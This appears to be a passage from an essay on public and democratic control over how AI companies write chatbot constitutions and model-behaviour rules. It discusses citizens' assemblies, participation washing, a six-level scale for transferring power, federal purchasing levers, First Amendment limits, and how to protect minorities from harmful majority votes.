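Most users never change a chatbot's default behaviour, so a company's decision about how to answer the mother can reach millions of families. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that small groups make such decisions in private. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, compares these companies to people who wrote a constitution without consulting the citizens.

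People who dislike how a model behaves can't always avoid it by using another product. Frazier and Reddie report that in March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court began working with an AI company on research, summaries and drafting. Someone with a case there can't choose which model helps to summarise it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out three common arguments for democratic control: it can make the use of power legitimate, it treats people as moral equals and protects them from domination, and it draws on knowledge that a small group lacks. The third argument can be tested, and the results so far are modest. Abiri cites the lower bias scores of the 2023 model trained on the public's rules as evidence that public input can improve a model, though that model's tendency not to take sides may explain much of the difference.

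The argument from equality doesn't depend on public input improving a model's scores. Abiri argues that publishing a constitution tells people what a company has decided but doesn't make the company answerable to them. This is his best point, because even a wise and open company could leave people with no way to change a rule they live under.

An elected legislature already has a mandate, so supporters of new citizens' bodies need to explain why it shouldn't decide how models behave. Their main answer is that Congress is slow and people don't trust it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that American officials have been making AI policy through private meetings and voluntary agreements, without a public vote. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The poll shows demand for outside control,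 but not for any particular rule about how a chatbot should talk to parents.

### Letting users choose

Many disputes would disappear if people could choose their own chatbot's manner and opinions. The mother might want blunt advice, and her neighbour advice that draws on their religion. Austin quotes Altman making a broader argument for this kind of freedom, that the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency.

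McMullan and Frazier describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for "A Thousand AI Constitutions". Every model would share a short "kernel" of rules, which might require it to obey the law, be honest, accept correction and avoid mass destruction. Companies, or perhaps one day individuals, could write the rest of each constitution.

User choice works best when the user bears the consequences. The mother can reasonably choose a brisk tone, but if she chooses a chatbot that always sides with parents, her daughter has to live with its advice. Someone also has to write the kernel and decide what honesty requires, so user choice reduces the number of decisions people have to make together but leaves the hardest ones.

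### When consultation is public relations

A company can ask a thousand people for their views, do what it had already planned, and then advertise that it listened. It gains credibility from the participants' time and experience without giving up any control. Critics call this participation washing. Mona Sloane and Abeba Birhane, each writing with colleagues, have warned that participation in AI can serve the organisations running it more than the people taking part. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) also describes participation washing as a real risk.

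Hahrie Han and her co-author take the criticism further in *AI and Democratic Publics*, arguing that research on AI and democracy, some of it funded by AI companies, focuses too narrowly on random selection and reasoned discussion. Her co-author writes in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics. A company that invites 1,000 strangers to a weekend of discussion chooses the subject and decides when the discussion ends. It has much less control over a union or a campaign group, whose members can keep pressing for what they want.

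Abiri's evidence for the charge is that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the company's 2023 experiment with public input. But *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public's rules to train a model it released, and OpenAI reworded parts of its Spec after its survey. So advice can change decisions even when nobody has to follow it. It can also be harder to refuse once a company publishes what people asked for, because the company then has to explain why it did something else.

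However, one clause is a small result for a thousand people's work, and the company chose which clause to use. To judge whether a consultation mattered, outsiders need to know what the company planned beforehand, what participants asked for, and why the company rejected any requests it rejected. OpenAI published a good deal about the requests and its reasons for rejecting some of them. If a company also published its draft rules before consulting anyone, outsiders could detect participation washing much more easily.

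### What would count as a transfer of power

*Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. It borrows the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Here is how the six levels would apply to rules on persuasion by a chatbot:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
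| 1 | A public process recommends rules, and the company interprets them as it likes. |
| 2 | The process writes complete rules. The company must adopt them unless it amends or vetoes them under criteria or a procedure set in advance. |
| 3 | The rules bind the company, unless an agreed procedure finds them impossible to carry out. |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when a condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model. |
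| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how these processes take place, with checks on one another. |

The OpenAI survey was at level 1, so the company was free to refuse the personalised political content that many participants wanted. At level 2, it could have refused only if it had listed the risk of manipulation as grounds for a veto, or followed a veto procedure it had already agreed to. At level 3, the participants' preference would have prevailed if the question was within their remit and the rule was feasible.

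A process at a higher level may cover only trivial decisions. A company could truthfully claim level 3 for giving the public a binding vote on how its chatbot says hello, so the framework also includes the question of which decisions the process covers. A higher level can also be worse, because a binding vote commits the company to a bad decision if participants are badly informed or an organised group has flooded the process. A cautious company could start with a binding process that lasts two years, or move to level 3 on one subject and stay at level 1 on others.

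Meta's history shows how such arrangements can fail. As Facebook, the company let users vote on some of its policies, but Frazier says low turnout doomed the effort. It later created an Oversight Board to rule on disputed decisions about posts. Frazier criticises the board because it lacks connection to ordinary users and can handle only a limited number of appeals. Rose, who used to work at Meta, considers it proof that an independent body can settle cases that a company struggles with. Both can be right, because a board of distinguished lawyers may judge cases well without representing ordinary users.

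### A citizens' council with buying power

Frazier's proposal would give a citizens' body power over companies without relying on the companies to volunteer it. A "People's AI Constitution Council" would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training on AI. They would choose three constitutions, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of them.

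The council would choose from existing drafts rather than write its own. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit drafts, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the drafts for serious gaps or risks and test how models trained on them behave. It could also reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

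This would be close to level 4 on the Democracy Levels scale for government purchases, since each new council could replace the old choices and its decisions would be binding. It would also meet Coyne's conditions reasonably well. The members would be a random sample, and companies would consent by bidding for contracts, though a company that depends on federal money might not feel free to refuse. The council would have no direct power over the chatbot on the mother's phone. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, but nobody has tested this.

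The council also shares a weakness with preference labeling, because its members can choose only among drafts that other people give them. If most drafts come from AI companies, all three winners may share assumptions that the public would reject, and each company can then pick the winner that suits it best. Experts from government and industry would prepare the members' training, so they could influence members before any vote. Like a small team of annotators, a random panel of 100 could easily include nobody from a small community. Letting members amend drafts from the start and hear from affected communities would address some of these problems.

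Frazier and Reddie propose an advisory body. Representative panels would work through cases that AI companies hadn't seen, such as a difficult legal dispute, and explain their decisions. The body's own committees would then compare each model's conclusions and reasons with the panel's, and give the results to the officials who choose which model to buy. Officials could still choose a model that reasons differently from the panel, but the difference would be visible. This body would transfer less power than the council would, but it would test how a model behaves instead of relying on its constitution.

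### Can a government dictate the text?

A simpler approach would be to set by law what companies' constitutions must contain. McMullan and Frazier argue that in the United States such a law would often violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. They point out that identifiable people write these documents to express a company's values, and that the public reads and argues about them.

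One hypothetical law would require every AI constitution to forbid "wokeness" and make companies certify their models as unbiased. Courts presume that laws targeting speech for its content are unconstitutional. They also resist attempts to force words into other people's documents. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

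The government could answer that an AI constitution is part of a machine and only happens to be in English. McMullan and Frazier accept that this might work for practical provisions, such as a reminder that the chatbot isn't a lawyer, but not for a company's views on honesty. The government could also call the document advertising, which gets less protection, but the document does much more than propose a sale. A narrow law that protects national security might survive even the strictest test. Few lawyers or scholars have examined the question directly, so these are only predictions about what courts would do.

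If the prediction is right, the objection would apply to a citizens' assembly with legal power over the text as well as to a president. But the government could still require companies to publish their constitutions, ban harmful conduct by their models, and refuse to buy models that don't meet its standards. Frazier's council relies on that last power.

The 2025 executive order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" also uses government purchasing to influence models, telling agencies to buy those that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Whoever holds office can therefore use the government's buying power as easily as a random panel could. A research agenda published by Lawfare warns that biased or political actors could capture AI constitutions in this way. Random selection makes the panel hard to pack, but the officials who brief it and test the models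 are easier to replace. For their own commission, Frazier and Reddie suggest staggered terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party.

### Who is the public for a worldwide model?

Frazier's 100 citizens would all be Americans, but if their choices spread to commercial products, those choices would also affect people in Lagos and Jakarta. In a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide, about 40 would live in the United States. No vote can settle who belongs in the sample, because someone must first decide who may vote.

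Companies could consult their users quickly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a week. She proposes starting with a global consultation run by AI models on the companies' own platforms. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, which could amend or replace the earlier results.

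Landemore accepts that a document based mainly on users' views would have limited legitimacy. She points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison shows how an unfair document can improve, but not why the people it leaves out should accept it in the meantime. The daughter, for example, may never have used her mother's chatbot, but she has at least as much at stake in its advice as her mother does.

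Using AI models to summarise the world's opinions would add another distortion. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualistic than any society surveyed. She suggests reporting results by region and having people check the models' work. She expects the final document to carry weight through reputation rather than courts, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, so a company could still ignore it.

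*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The paper is about how fast companies should develop AI, but its argument for independence also applies to model behaviour. It argues that a company can't reassure its rivals by bringing in evaluators who judge it by its own thresholds. Similarly, people who distrust a company have little reason to trust an assembly if the company pays for it, writes its briefing and summarises its conclusions. An independent assembly would still need a source of money and expert advice, and it would remain at level 1 without an agreement to act on its findings.

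The whole world may not need to decide every rule together. People everywhere have a stake in whether a model helps build a biological weapon, so a shared rule makes sense. Rules for how a chatbot discusses a teenager's duties to her parents could vary by country or by user. But a regional default can be unfair to residents who disagree with it.

### When a majority wants something harmful

Suppose 70% of a representative group votes that a chatbot should always support parents' authority, and a fourteen-year-old then tells it that her father hits her. Following the vote could put her in danger. Most people in the majority probably weren't thinking of someone like her, and asking them about this case might change the result. But some majorities will still want something harmful after considering it.

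Frazier and Reddie don't think public judgment should bind officials, partly because a model that scores well for matching public opinion will also copy the public's mistakes. Judges and agencies sometimes have good legal or technical reasons to depart from popular opinion. On subjects that deeply divide the public, such as abortion, they would test whether a model can present the competing positions fairly instead of scoring it against an average view that almost nobody holds.

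Coyne's account also limits authority to verdicts that take a reasonable view of the question. He notes that people have more reason to accept majority decisions when they can expect to win some other votes. That offers little reassurance to a small religious or disabled community that loses every time. *Democratic AI is Possible* treats human rights and the rule of law as part of what people commonly mean by democracy. On that view, protecting the girl from the majority doesn't make the process less democratic.

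The practical solution is to agree on some limits before the vote. The forum post on assemblies recommends that assemblies set the bounds of emergency action in advance and later review whether officials respected them. The same approach could work for chatbots. A short list of limits might require a model to help a child in danger and forbid it to help anyone commit serious violence, whatever a panel decides. If the list grows too long, there will be little left to vote on, and if the company can add to it after seeing the result, it can still veto what the panel decided.

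Someone also has to decide whether a particular vote breaks the limits. A company has an interest in calling unwelcome results harmful, even when its concern is sincere. OpenAI gave a specific reason for rejecting personalised political persuasion. In a level 2 process with an independent referee, it would have had to convince the referee, who might well have upheld its veto.
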